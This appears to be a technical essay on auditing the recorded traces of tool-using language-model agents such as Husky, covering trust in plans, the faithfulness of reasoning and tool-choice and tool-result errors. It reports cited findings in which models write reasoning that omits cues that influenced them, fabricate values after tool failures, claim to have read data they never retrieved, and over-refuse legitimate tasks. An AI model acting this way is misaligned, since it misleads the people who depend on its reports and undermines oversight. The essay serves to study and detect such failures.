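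People seem to trust plans especially easily. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the six tasks came with a flawed plan. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted any given flawed plan. One flawed plan put two currency transactions in a single step, and the agent carried out only one. A reader could easily miss this problem in the plan, but the third check would reveal it, because the action covers only half of the step.

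It is less clear that a readable record makes people trust wrong answers more than they would without it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
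|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| an argument for the answer, written afterward | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, reasoning traces made participants more likely to accept right answers, but neither more nor less likely to accept wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Arguments for and against an answer did better, which suggests that an auditor should look for reasons why a step might be wrong as well as reasons to accept it.

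Participants were poor at telling whether the reasoning had helped them. They judged 56% of the answers correctly when they rated the reasoning helpful, compared with 67% when they rated it unhelpful. They also accepted 87% of the answers whose reasoning they rated helpful. An auditor should therefore check the raw results even when a trace is easy to follow.

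## Whether the recorded steps produced the answer

A run can pass all five of the auditor's checks even if its recorded steps did not produce its answer. Suppose the planner had memorized that the answer to the map question is 1,972. It could still write three sensible steps, collect three correct outputs and then give the memorized number. The auditor would find no mismatch, because the memorized answer and the calculated one are the same.

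Modular design helps an auditor somewhat here because Husky's models share only text. For example, the planner's decision can reach the code writer only through the input that the program sends it. If the trace includes that input, an auditor can see everything that passed between the two models. A single-model agent's log can be just as complete, but each decision has the whole context as its input, so the log rules out few possible influences on that decision. The record is therefore more useful when each module receives less input.

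### What can influence a module besides the step

Husky's expert models receive the full question as well as the step they are assigned. In the map example, the code writer needed the question for the scale and the rounding requirement. But the same access would let an expert model solve more than its step, or ignore the step and work from the question.

Each model also has knowledge from its training. When the code writer puts 268,597 into its code, an auditor can't tell from the trace whether the figure came from the history or from training.

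| Module in Husky | What it reads | What else could affect its output |
|---|---|---|
| planner | question and history | its own knowledge, including a memorized answer |
| expert models | question, history and step | the rest of the question, earlier outputs and their own knowledge |
| rewriter, after code | question, step, code and raw result | the rest of the question and its own knowledge |
| rewriter, after a search | step and raw result | its own knowledge |
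| Python | code | nothing else in the run |

The code determines Python's result, so that link needs no further test. Every other row involves a language model, and the trace doesn't record what happens inside the model. Husky's planner also outputs its steps without reasons for them.

### An experiment with isolated subquestions

In 2023, researchers mostly at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning becomes more faithful when the model has less context for each part of it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering multiple-choice questions:

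- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in one context, then chooses an answer.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes a subquestion, answers it and goes on to the next, still in one context.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes a list of subquestions, and separate calls answer them without the original question or the other subquestions. The model then revises the list, copying earlier answers into later subquestions where needed. When it has enough information, a final call reads the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses.

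One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In the factored version, one call receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and another receives the same question about Paramore. Neither call indicates that the dates will be compared.

The experiment tested a single model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four sets: StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA, the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

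Nobody can observe directly whether reasoning is faithful, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured signs of faithfulness. First, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. A model that relies on its reasoning should need most of it to reach its final answer. Next, they had the model insert a mistake into a randomly chosen step and rewrite the reasoning from there. The answer should often change if it depends on the reasoning.

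The remaining two tests each added a bias that the model was unlikely to mention. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". If accuracy fell, the bias had affected the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no mention of the bias in the model's reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
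|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

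Of the three methods, isolating the subquestions gave the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy was still 2.1 points higher than with worked examples without reasoning. Some of the lost accuracy came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated such a question unchanged and still got no answer.

The middle column suggests that subquestions and isolation have different effects. Writing subquestions in one context was enough to make the answer much more sensitive to mistakes, but the user's suggestion hurt accuracy even more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. Only isolation reduced that loss, probably because the calls that answered the subquestions never received the suggestion. The final call did receive it, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

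Even the isolated reasoning was far from fully faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If so, at most about half of those mistakes changed it. Some answers may have stayed the same by chance, since two of the four question sets offered only two choices per question.

Another result shows that lost information can look like faithfulness. When users described their political or philosophical views before asking a question, the factored method disagreed with them in 14.7% of answers, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as a gain, because the subquestions probably left out the user's views.

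### Where Husky falls

Husky makes a separate call for each step, as in factored decomposition, but sends the question and history with it, as in decomposition in one context. If a user added "I think it's about 2,500" to the map question, the planner and all four expert models would receive that remark. Python and the rewriter that handles search results would not, so the remark couldn't directly affect how the rewriter reports the area of Texas.

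If the 2023 results carry over, Husky's answers should depend on its recorded steps more than a model's answers depend on an ordinary chain of thought, but a suggestion in the question could still affect Husky's answers. Kim and colleagues did not test Husky's faithfulness, so this is an inference from an older model on different tasks.

A developer could withhold the question and history from Husky's code writer by making the planner write complete steps, such as "Subtract 71,362 from 268,597, divide by 100 and round to the nearest whole number." An auditor could then be much surer that the code came from the step. But the planner would have to copy every value correctly, and vague steps would fail more often.

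Some systems isolate their workers. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a planner hands mathematical proofs to sub-agents that cannot read its conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files it gives them. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the planner similarly chooses the context for each sub-agent.

A sub-agent described as isolated may still receive information about other tasks. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with many sub-agents, isolation removes a sub-agent's read access to the shared board, but its prompt still lists the name and status of every task and the latest tool input of each running task. An auditor should therefore judge isolation from the stored inputs.

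### Changing the record and running on

There is a more direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a recorded step: change the step, let the agent continue and look at the new answer. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, states this test formally for agents. If a run has steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and answer *a*, the tester replaces one step *s*ₖ with a contradictory one and has the agent write everything after it again, which gives a new answer *a*\*. The score is

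φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

where *S* is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the change made almost no difference. Khanzadeh's results rest on only 30 traces, so the method is more useful than the rates. The score also treats any change as a good sign, even a change to a nonsensical answer. For a calculation, an auditor can do better by working out what the new answer should be.

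On the map question, the auditor could take the history after both searches and lower the recorded area of Texas by 10,000 square miles, to 258,597. The difference would then be 187,235 square miles, so the answer should fall by 100, to 1,872. Restarting Husky at this point is easy because its planner reads only the question and the history.

| What happens next | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The code contains 258597 and the answer is 1,872. | The answer depends on the recorded area. |
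| The code contains 268597 and the answer is 1,972. | The code writer used an area from its own knowledge. |
| The code prints 1872, but the answer is 1,972. | The rewriter or the planner replaced the result. The rewriter's output shows which. |
| The planner searches for Texas again. | The planner may have rejected the altered figure. |

The last outcome is still faithful, because if the new search returns 268,597 and the code uses it, the record shows where the answer came from. Khanzadeh penalizes an agent that notices the contradiction and returns to its original answer, but that seems too strict when the record includes the correction.

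The auditor can also test whether an expert model follows its step. Suppose the auditor changes the third step to request the combined area of the two states on the map instead of the difference. The code should then give 3,400, because 339,959 divided by 100 is 3,399.59. If the code writer still subtracts, it is working from the question rather than the step. The auditor should stop after this one call, since the planner might add another step because 3,400 doesn't answer the question.

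The change should be large enough to alter the rounded answer but small enough to remain plausible. Adding 10 square miles to Texas gives 1,972.45, which still rounds to 1,972, so an unchanged answer would not show whether it depended on the edited area. Reducing Texas to 900 square miles would probably make the planner search again. The auditor should also rerun the original history a few times, because the rewriter's wording varies between runs, and reuse stored search results in case Google's have changed.

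If altering a recorded step changes the answer, the agent used that step in the altered run. This is good evidence, but not proof, that it also used the step in the original run. When the agent's memory and the recorded history agree, it could use either. Altering the step makes them disagree, which may change how the agent behaves.

### How often models follow an altered record

Tests of this kind on other tasks suggest that models often don't follow an altered record. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, had 12 models fill in a structure, such as a marking checklist, and then give a result that the structure fully determines, such as the total score. They then edited the structure and asked for the result again. On three of four benchmarks, the result matched the structure before the edit but not after it in roughly 20% of cases, on average. On the fourth, this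 happened in about 7% of cases.

The largest gap came from a 235-billion-parameter model that traced a short program line by line and then predicted its output. Its prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model seems to have worked out the output from the program, which was still in its prompt. An expert model in Husky also has the question, so it could similarly answer without relying on the planner's step.

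In a second experiment, the models passed the structure to a tool that calculated the result. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, so part of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation rather than from ignoring the structure. Husky's [code] steps have the same advantage because Python does the arithmetic. But the models in the experiment only had to copy the structure into the tool call, while Husky's code writer also decides what to calculate.

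Stronger instructions were less useful. Somov and colleagues told two models that someone might have edited the structure and that they should trust it over the original input. This helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

Reasoning can also strongly affect what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small models that had to move files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had switched but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before each command, about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. Without reasoning, the rate was 23%. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a slightly different history, the agents acted on it even though their own history contradicted it.

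Another test covered earlier conclusions that had gone out of date. In 75 cases, the prompt included an earlier note that a file was unlocked, followed by a message that made the note wrong. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it did no fresh reasoning and in 21 when it did. Husky's planner doesn't reason before it writes, and its history is a list of earlier conclusions. If a second search corrects the area of Washington, both figures stay in the history, so an auditor should check which one the code uses.

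### Planners that reason before they write

Newer planners often write down their reasoning. ToolOrchestra's planner reasons before each call, and AgentFlow's planner writes a justification for each sub-goal. An auditor can read this reasoning, but it may leave out what influenced the planner.

Researchers often measure such omissions by adding a hint to a question and counting how often the reasoning mentions the hint when it influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depended on how the reasoning was judged, and one model scored 81.0% with one method and 71.9% with another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned hints less than 20% of the time. These results vary too much for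 any single rate to be applied to a new planner.

For agents, it matters whether the influence comes from the user or from a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models for opinions on disputed matters, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's views, such as emails or notes, with identical wording either in the user's message or in a tool result.

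For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to mention tailoring the answer to the user's views when the evidence came from a tool rather than the user's message. Answers that matched the user's views without mentioning this were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this difference for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning mentioned tailoring less often when the evidence was in the user's message.

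These tests concern opinions and use tool calls that the researchers wrote, so they don't show how often a planner would omit the source of a fact such as a state's area. Because a planner gets most of its new information from tools, an auditor still shouldn't assume that its written reasoning includes every result that affected the answer.

An agent's next step may not follow from its reasoning, even when that reasoning is complete. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents playing poker, where a program can check each decision against the agent's own numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its stated decision in only 0.7% of its actions, but in one run, 13.9% of its decisions broke the rule it had just written down. In one hand, its figures and rule required a raise, but it called, describing the hand as marginal. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically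 cut the rate of rule-breaking decisions to 6.8%.

A planner's tag is like the poker agent's stated decision, except that the program always carries out the tag. The link between the planner's reasoning and the step is weaker, so an auditor should check whether the step follows from the reasoning. Wang also shows why a fixed tag is useful to an auditor. When a program tried to extract Haiku's decisions from ordinary sentences, it wrongly made 26.4% of them look inconsistent with the action.

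Training may make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. AgentFlow's developers trained its planner with this kind of reward but report no test of the planner's faithfulness.

Dividing the agent into modules limits how much unfaithful reasoning can distort the record. AgentFlow's executor, for example, never receives the planner's justification, so the planner's real reasons can affect the executor only through the text it does receive. An auditor can therefore test the effect of that text by changing it, as with Husky, and treat the justification as a separate claim.

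If the trace includes the planner's reasoning, the auditor can change that too and see whether the next step changes accordingly. The program has to save the reasoning as the planner writes it, because some chat formats, including the standard one for Qwen3, remove it from the prompt on later turns.

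## When a step gets the wrong tool tag

Husky's program sends each step to whichever model the planner's tag names. A wrong tag can send a step to a model that does it badly, and it also changes what evidence the step leaves. The trace may then look normal even though the answer is wrong, or it may leave no way to check a correct answer.

### How each error shows in the trace

In the second of the five checks, an auditor looks for tagging errors by comparing the tag with the step and the planner's instruction. The examples in this table are invented changes to the run on the map question.

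| Error | Example | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic goes to a model that only writes text. | [math] Compute the difference in area on the map. | The output has a newly calculated number, but there is no code. |
| A model recalls a fact instead of searching for it. | [commonsense] Find the area of Texas. | The output has a figure that is not in the question or history, and there is no query. |
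| The agent searches for something it already knows. | [search] Find the area of Texas, after an earlier step found it. | The query asks for a value that the question or history already gives. |
| The planner finishes too early. | [finish] straight after the two searches. | The final answer matches no earlier output. |
| The tag is sound but the step is badly worded. | [search] Find the size of Washington. | The tag, step and query agree, but the result is about something else, such as population. |

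A program can search thousands of traces for the first two errors by listing the numbers in [math] and [commonsense] outputs that do not appear in the question or history. A person then decides which of those numbers matter.

A needless search can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as well as waste a little time and money. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool's result contradicts what they remember. When the model was right and the tool was wrong, the four models tested kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. They followed correct tool results 86.0% to 93.1% of the time, so they mostly accepted the tool's result whether it was right or wrong.

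A run can end too early without the planner choosing to finish. In the simplest agent design described in *SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026), the program treats any reply without a well-formed tool request as the final answer. A model that adds a few words around its request can therefore end the run by accident, and the user receives a broken request instead of an answer. *PruneTIR* (2026) describes another kind of early finish, in which models stopped reflecting on their work after a series of failed tool calls and jumped to a wrong conclusion.

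When a step is badly worded, changing its tag won't help. The auditor should record the error under the first check, because the planner's instruction is wrong.

### A constructed run with one wrong tag

The following trace is constructed. It differs from the earlier run on the map question only in the first tag and what follows from it.

| Step | Tag | Query or code | Raw result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
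| Find the area of Texas in square miles. | [commonsense] | none | none | The area of Texas is 261,232 square miles. |
| Find the area of Washington in square miles. | [search] | area of Washington state in square miles | 71,362 square miles | The area of Washington is 71,362 square miles. |
| Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map. | [code] | `print(round((261232 - 71362) / 100))` | 1899 | Texas will be 1,899 square inches larger than Washington on this map. |
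| The answer is 1,899. | [finish] | none | none | none |

The difference is now 189,870 square miles, or 1,898.7 square inches, so the answer is 73 too low. The trace has no obvious error. The second and third steps pass all five checks, and Python did the subtraction correctly. The trace is also faithful, because the recalled figure is the one that produced the answer.

The first step passes the first check. An auditor could argue either way on the second, because the planner's instruction assigns widely known facts to [commonsense] and specific knowledge to [search]. The step leaves no evidence for the other three checks.

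Looking up the Texas figure may not settle the matter, because 261,232 square miles is the state's land area and 268,597 includes its water. The figure for Washington also includes water, so the run subtracts a total area from a land area. Using land area for both states would give about 1,948 square inches, so 1,899 is wrong under either definition. A source next to the Texas figure would probably have shown which area it was.

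The planner couldn't have detected the problem either, because its history doesn't include the tags. They would be easy to add, but the planner would need training examples in the new format.

### Measuring tool choice separately from success

A score for final answers counts the constructed run as one failure and gives no reason. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes this complaint about pass-or-fail scores in general. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a simple alternative, in which someone labels the correct tool for every step:

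tool-selection accuracy = steps with the correct tool ÷ all steps

The constructed run has three correct tags out of four, a score of 75%, even though its answer is wrong. A run with four correct tags and a badly worded query could score 100% and also give a wrong answer, so a report needs to show both tag accuracy and answer correctness. *TPS-Bench* (2025) uses a language model to rate tool selection and task completion separately. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) scores the sequence of tool calls as well as the final answer.

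In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tests whether models call a tool when they need one. Of its 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, 750 need a tool and 250 don't. In the tasks that need one, the tool returns an invented value that contradicts what a model has probably memorized. A model that answers from memory therefore gives itself away. These are some of the results for 19 models:

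| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Called a tool and ignored the result | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |

Apart from the two Llama-3.1 models, no model called a needless tool in more than 1.6% of the relevant tasks, but every model skipped needed tools in at least 11.8%. An auditor with limited time should therefore look for missing searches before needless ones. Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues built AgentFlow's planner, had the highest skip rate of the 19 models. The Llama models had the opposite habit of calling tools constantly, but they still skipped some that were needed. Each task involves a single model and at most one round of tool calls, so the rates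 may differ for a planner that chooses a tag at every step.

Choosing from a large catalogue is harder. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) counts a choice as correct only if the model selects exactly the expected set of tools. On 2,124 requests, an 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 36.2% of the time after imitation training and 41.5% after reinforcement learning. This rule understates the model's ability if a different set of tools would also have worked.

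Strehlow and colleagues avoid that problem by listing acceptable alternatives for their 102 tools. They also check the order of calls, so an agent gets no credit for guessing a value it should have looked up first. A run is "correct" if it makes all the expected calls and "perfect" if it also makes no others. Their most divided design, in which an orchestrator passes subtasks to groups of models, had the largest drop from correct runs to perfect ones. It found many of the right tools but also made many unnecessary calls. This may be partly because the orchestrator sees only the tools' names, not their descriptions.

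### Planners that favor certain tools

Some planners choose the same tool so often that the pattern matters more than any single tag. Su and colleagues counted each planner's calls when it could use basic tools and other language models. The table gives average calls per task across three benchmarks, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without access to the other models.

| Planner | Calls to GPT-5 | Calls to GPT-5-mini | All calls | Score, basic tools only | Score, other models added |
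|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 30.6 |

GPT-5 sent over half of its calls to its smaller version, and its score fell by 13.9 points. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-5's preference for the smaller model. But they also instructed planners to keep costs low, which may partly explain why GPT-5 chose the cheaper model.

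Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-8B were just as one-sided, but their scores rose because they mostly called a model stronger than themselves. Relying mostly on one tool can therefore help. It hurts when that tool is worse at the task than the planner alone, and it wastes money when a cheaper tool would have done. An auditor needs to rerun some steps with a different tool to tell these cases apart.

After training, AgentFlow's planner largely stopped using Google Search on the medical questions in MedQA, but its use of Google Search rose by 42.0% on the general questions in 2Wiki. Li and colleagues conclude that the planner learned to choose tools that suit the task.

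The scores are only weak evidence for this. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 77.2% on 2Wiki but by only 4 points on MedQA, even though the choice of tools changed a lot there. Training may also have improved the wording of the sub-goals, and Li and colleagues don't test the new tool choices with the old wording. The small gain on MedQA suggests that most of the earlier Google searches were good enough.

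### Using another tool in place of the required one

A planner may also face a step for which the right tool is missing. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built paired versions of tasks in simulated software, such as email and banking systems. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. For some pairs, they created the second version by removing a tool or capability that the task needs.

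In one case, the agent had to read a student's application in a financial-aid portal, but the tool for reading applications was missing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and reported their findings as if they had read the application. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it had reviewed "the application details", although the tool it used returned only data about exemptions. Five other models noticed that the tool was missing and declined the task.

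An auditor can find this kind of substitution in a trace by comparing the tool's name with the claim in the output. Someone who reads only the output will miss it. In another case, a model told the user that the required word-counting tool was missing but completed the later steps anyway. That admission helps an auditor, but the later steps still depend on a count that the model never properly made.

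In a disaster-relief task, Gemini 3 Flash called no tools. It invented stocks of bottled water and medical kits, and gave an identifier for a request it had never submitted.

Husky's [commonsense] model accepts any step that the other tags don't cover. If the search engine were unavailable, the planner could send the same question to that model and get a fluent answer. An auditor should be suspicious of a [commonsense] step that repeats a failed [search] step.

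### When a wrong tag does no harm

Husky's expert models can often complete a step correctly despite a poor tag because they all read the question and the history as well as the step. In the earlier run about zinc and aluminum, the planner sent decimal arithmetic to the math model, which got it right. If the planner sent the math model the subtraction in the map question, the model would have both areas and the scale, and might well calculate 1,972.

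Because of rounding, the recalled figure can also be slightly wrong without changing the answer. With 71,362 square miles for Washington, any recalled area of Texas from 268,512 to 268,611 square miles still leads to 1,972.

A wrong tag that does no harm in one task may cause an error in another. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a support ticket's priority based on two counts taken from files. The agent set the priority to 2 without counting. That was correct only because the true counts, 20 and 18, did not exceed 20. If one of the files had contained a few more items, the same behavior could have given the wrong priority.

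For each doubtful tag, an auditor can record whether it changed the answer and whether it removed evidence. If the [commonsense] model had recalled 268,597, the answer to the map question would have been right, but the trace would still have had no source for that number.

### Remedies

**Rules that force a tool.** Husky's program could enforce the planner's rule about which numbers belong under [code], but the wording of a step is a poor guide to which tool it needs. For example, "Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map" contains no numbers. *AppSelectBench* (2025), which tests the choice among more than 100 desktop applications, also reports that rules based on keywords or listed capabilities produce only surface-level choices.

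A rule about outputs would work better here. If a [commonsense] output contains a figure that is not in the question or history, the program could repeat the step as a [search]. This rule would catch the recalled area of Texas in the constructed run. It would also add searches for figures the model had already given correctly, and the *MemToC* results suggest that an incorrect search result would then usually override the model's correct figure. If the two figures differ, the program should keep both and look for another source.

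Rules in a prompt are easier to add but less predictable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave three models strict instructions, including one never to substitute a different tool for a required one. The share of pairs in which the model handled both versions correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. With the instructions, Opus held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 18.8%. The instructions also covered unclear requests and risky actions, so the separate effect of the tool rule is unknown.

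**The probability of the tag.** Because Husky's planner is an open model, the program can read the probability of every tag. A close call between [commonsense] and [search] would be a good reason to search. But the planner writes the tag before the step, so the probability of [search] covers every search it might go on to request, including one for Washington. To compare tags for one particular step *s*, the program can calculate how likely the planner is to write that sentence after each tag:

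*P*(*t* | *s*) = *p*(*t*) × *p*(*s* | *t*) / the sum of the same product over all tags

Suppose the planner gives [commonsense] a probability of 0.6 and [search] 0.4. Suppose it also gives the sentence about Texas a probability of 0.3 after [commonsense] and 0.5 after [search]. The products are 0.18 and 0.20, so [search] is slightly more likely for this sentence (0.20 / 0.38 = 53%), although the planner would have written [commonsense].

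Kim and colleagues don't report tag probabilities, so we don't know how well a near-tie between tags predicts an error. Looking for near-ties will also miss wrong tags that the planner chose with high confidence. Such mistakes are likely if training rewarded only correct answers, because it would then have left bad tags in place.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal state contains useful information about the right tool. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined cases where models had chosen the wrong tool and measured their attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In 80% of these cases, the model gave the most attention to the correct tool's description. Moving or repeating that description in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while intervening in the model's internal computation fixed 59% to 91%. A method that used attention to choose the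 tool, without being told the right one, improved accuracy by 11.9 points on one benchmark and 14.9 on another. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for a planner like GPT-5.

Giving a planner fewer tools to choose from leaves less room for confusion but may omit the right tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose correctly when a shortlist contained only the right tool, but one-tool shortlists included the right tool for just 65.0% of requests. Adjusting the list's length to each request worked better than always showing five tools. This could help a planner like Orchestrator, but Husky already has only four working tags.

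Another model could read the question, history and step, and choose a tag without seeing the planner's choice. If both models had the same bias, their agreement would be weak evidence that the tag was right. In Su and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1, Qwen3-8B and two other planners from different developers all called GPT-5 more than any other tool. Running the step under both tags and comparing the results is more informative. For the area of Texas, this would give 261,232 and 268,597, and the program could flag the difference before the planner used either figure. This adds a step each time, so it makes most sense for figures that the final answer depends on.

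When a tool returns an error, the planner can try a different one. *AI Agent Systems* recommends measuring the recovery rate, the share of runs with a tool failure that still finish successfully. *PruneTIR* suggests switching early, because a model that can't fix a failed call within a few turns usually keeps failing. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, AgentFlow's untrained planner kept repeating the same errors, while the trained planner took a new approach on the fourth turn, after two failed attempts. But rerouting needs a visible failure. In the constructed run, the [commonsense] model returned a plausible number on the first try, so nothing prompted the planner to reroute the step.

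## When a tool's result is missing, wrong or misread

An agent can choose the right tool and still record something false. When Husky searches for the area of Texas, this can happen in three ways:

- **Missing result:** the snippet doesn't give the area, and the rewriter invents one.
- **False result:** the snippet gives a wrong but plausible area, and the agent accepts it.
- **Misread result:** the snippet gives the right area, but the rewriter reports it wrongly.

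All three leave the same kind of sentence in the solution history, "The area of Texas is" followed by a wrong figure. The planner can't tell them apart, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Where Husky is exposed

Husky's search tool can fail without an error message, because Google nearly always returns a top result. If that result's snippet doesn't contain the answer, the rewriter still receives normal-looking text.

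The demonstrations that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 to collect training data include a good and a bad response to a search snippet that lacks the needed information. In the good one, the search was for the studio that distributed the film *The Game*, and the snippet only described the plot. The output stated that the information was missing, and the next step searched again with a clearer query. In the bad one, the search was for a film with a producer of *Flatliners*. The snippet didn't mention him, and the output stated that there was no such film, which one snippet can't establish.

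For factual questions, Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to retry a step if the search result did not solve it. Their instructions for questions that mix facts and calculation, like the map question, leave this out. Husky's planner may therefore have learned less about recovering from a failed search on such questions.

If code stops with an error or prints nothing, the rewriter still has the question, the step and the code, which may be enough for it to produce an answer. A language model's arithmetic would then appear in the history as the output of a [code] step.

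Husky is vulnerable to false search results because it reads only one snippet per search and has no second figure to compare. Accuracy scores may not reveal these errors, because Kim and colleagues used the same kind of Google result to build the answers in HuskyQA. If the people who checked the test answers missed a wrong figure, the agent could give the same wrong figure as the answer key.

The program can also introduce an error by rounding a correct result to four decimal places. Suppose a disease affects 4 people in 25,000, and a [code] step computes the rate as 0.00016. The rewriter receives 0.0002. If a later step multiplies that rate by a population of 30 million, it gets 6,000 cases instead of 4,800, although Python did both calculations correctly.

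Misread results are hard for Husky to catch because the planner has only the rewriter's sentence to go on.

### A constructed run with the wrong unit

In this constructed variant of the map question, Google gives the area of Texas in square kilometers.

| Step | Tag | Query or code | Raw result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the area of Texas in square miles. | [search] | area of Texas in square miles | 695,662 km² | The area of Texas is 695,662 square miles. |
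| Find the area of Washington in square miles. | [search] | area of Washington state in square miles | 71,362 square miles | The area of Washington is 71,362 square miles. |
| Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map. | [code] | `print(round((695662 - 71362) / 100))` | 6243 | Texas will be 6,243 square inches larger than Washington on this map. |
| The answer is 6,243. | [finish] | none | none | none |

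The snippet is right, since 695,662 square kilometers is 268,597 square miles. The rewriter copied the number from the snippet and the unit from the step, and the final answer is more than three times too large.

The first step fails only the last of the auditor's five checks, which compares the output with the raw result. Even that check would miss the error if the auditor compared only the numbers, because every digit matches. The [code] step passes all five. Its figures agree with the history, and Python calculates the difference correctly.

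The rewriter could have avoided the error by converting the area itself, but language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes. It could also have written "695,662 square kilometers" and left the planner to add a [code] step for the conversion. That takes an extra step, but an auditor can rerun the conversion.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when its tool returns no usable value. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values from fictional company systems, such as the balance of a bank account. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call a tool for each request, and every call returned something unusable. The main results cover the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose.

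Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if it presents a value that the tool's result can't support, or if it refuses for a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. Almost all of these presented a value. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
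|---|---|
| a redacted value | 45.3% |
| corrupted text | 23.3% |
| outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| an empty result | 8.1% |
| a result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| a server error | 0.0% |
| a timeout | 0.0% |

The tool reported an error in the last two rows and success in the other six. An irrelevant snippet in Husky belongs with those six, because the rewriter gets no signal that the search has failed.

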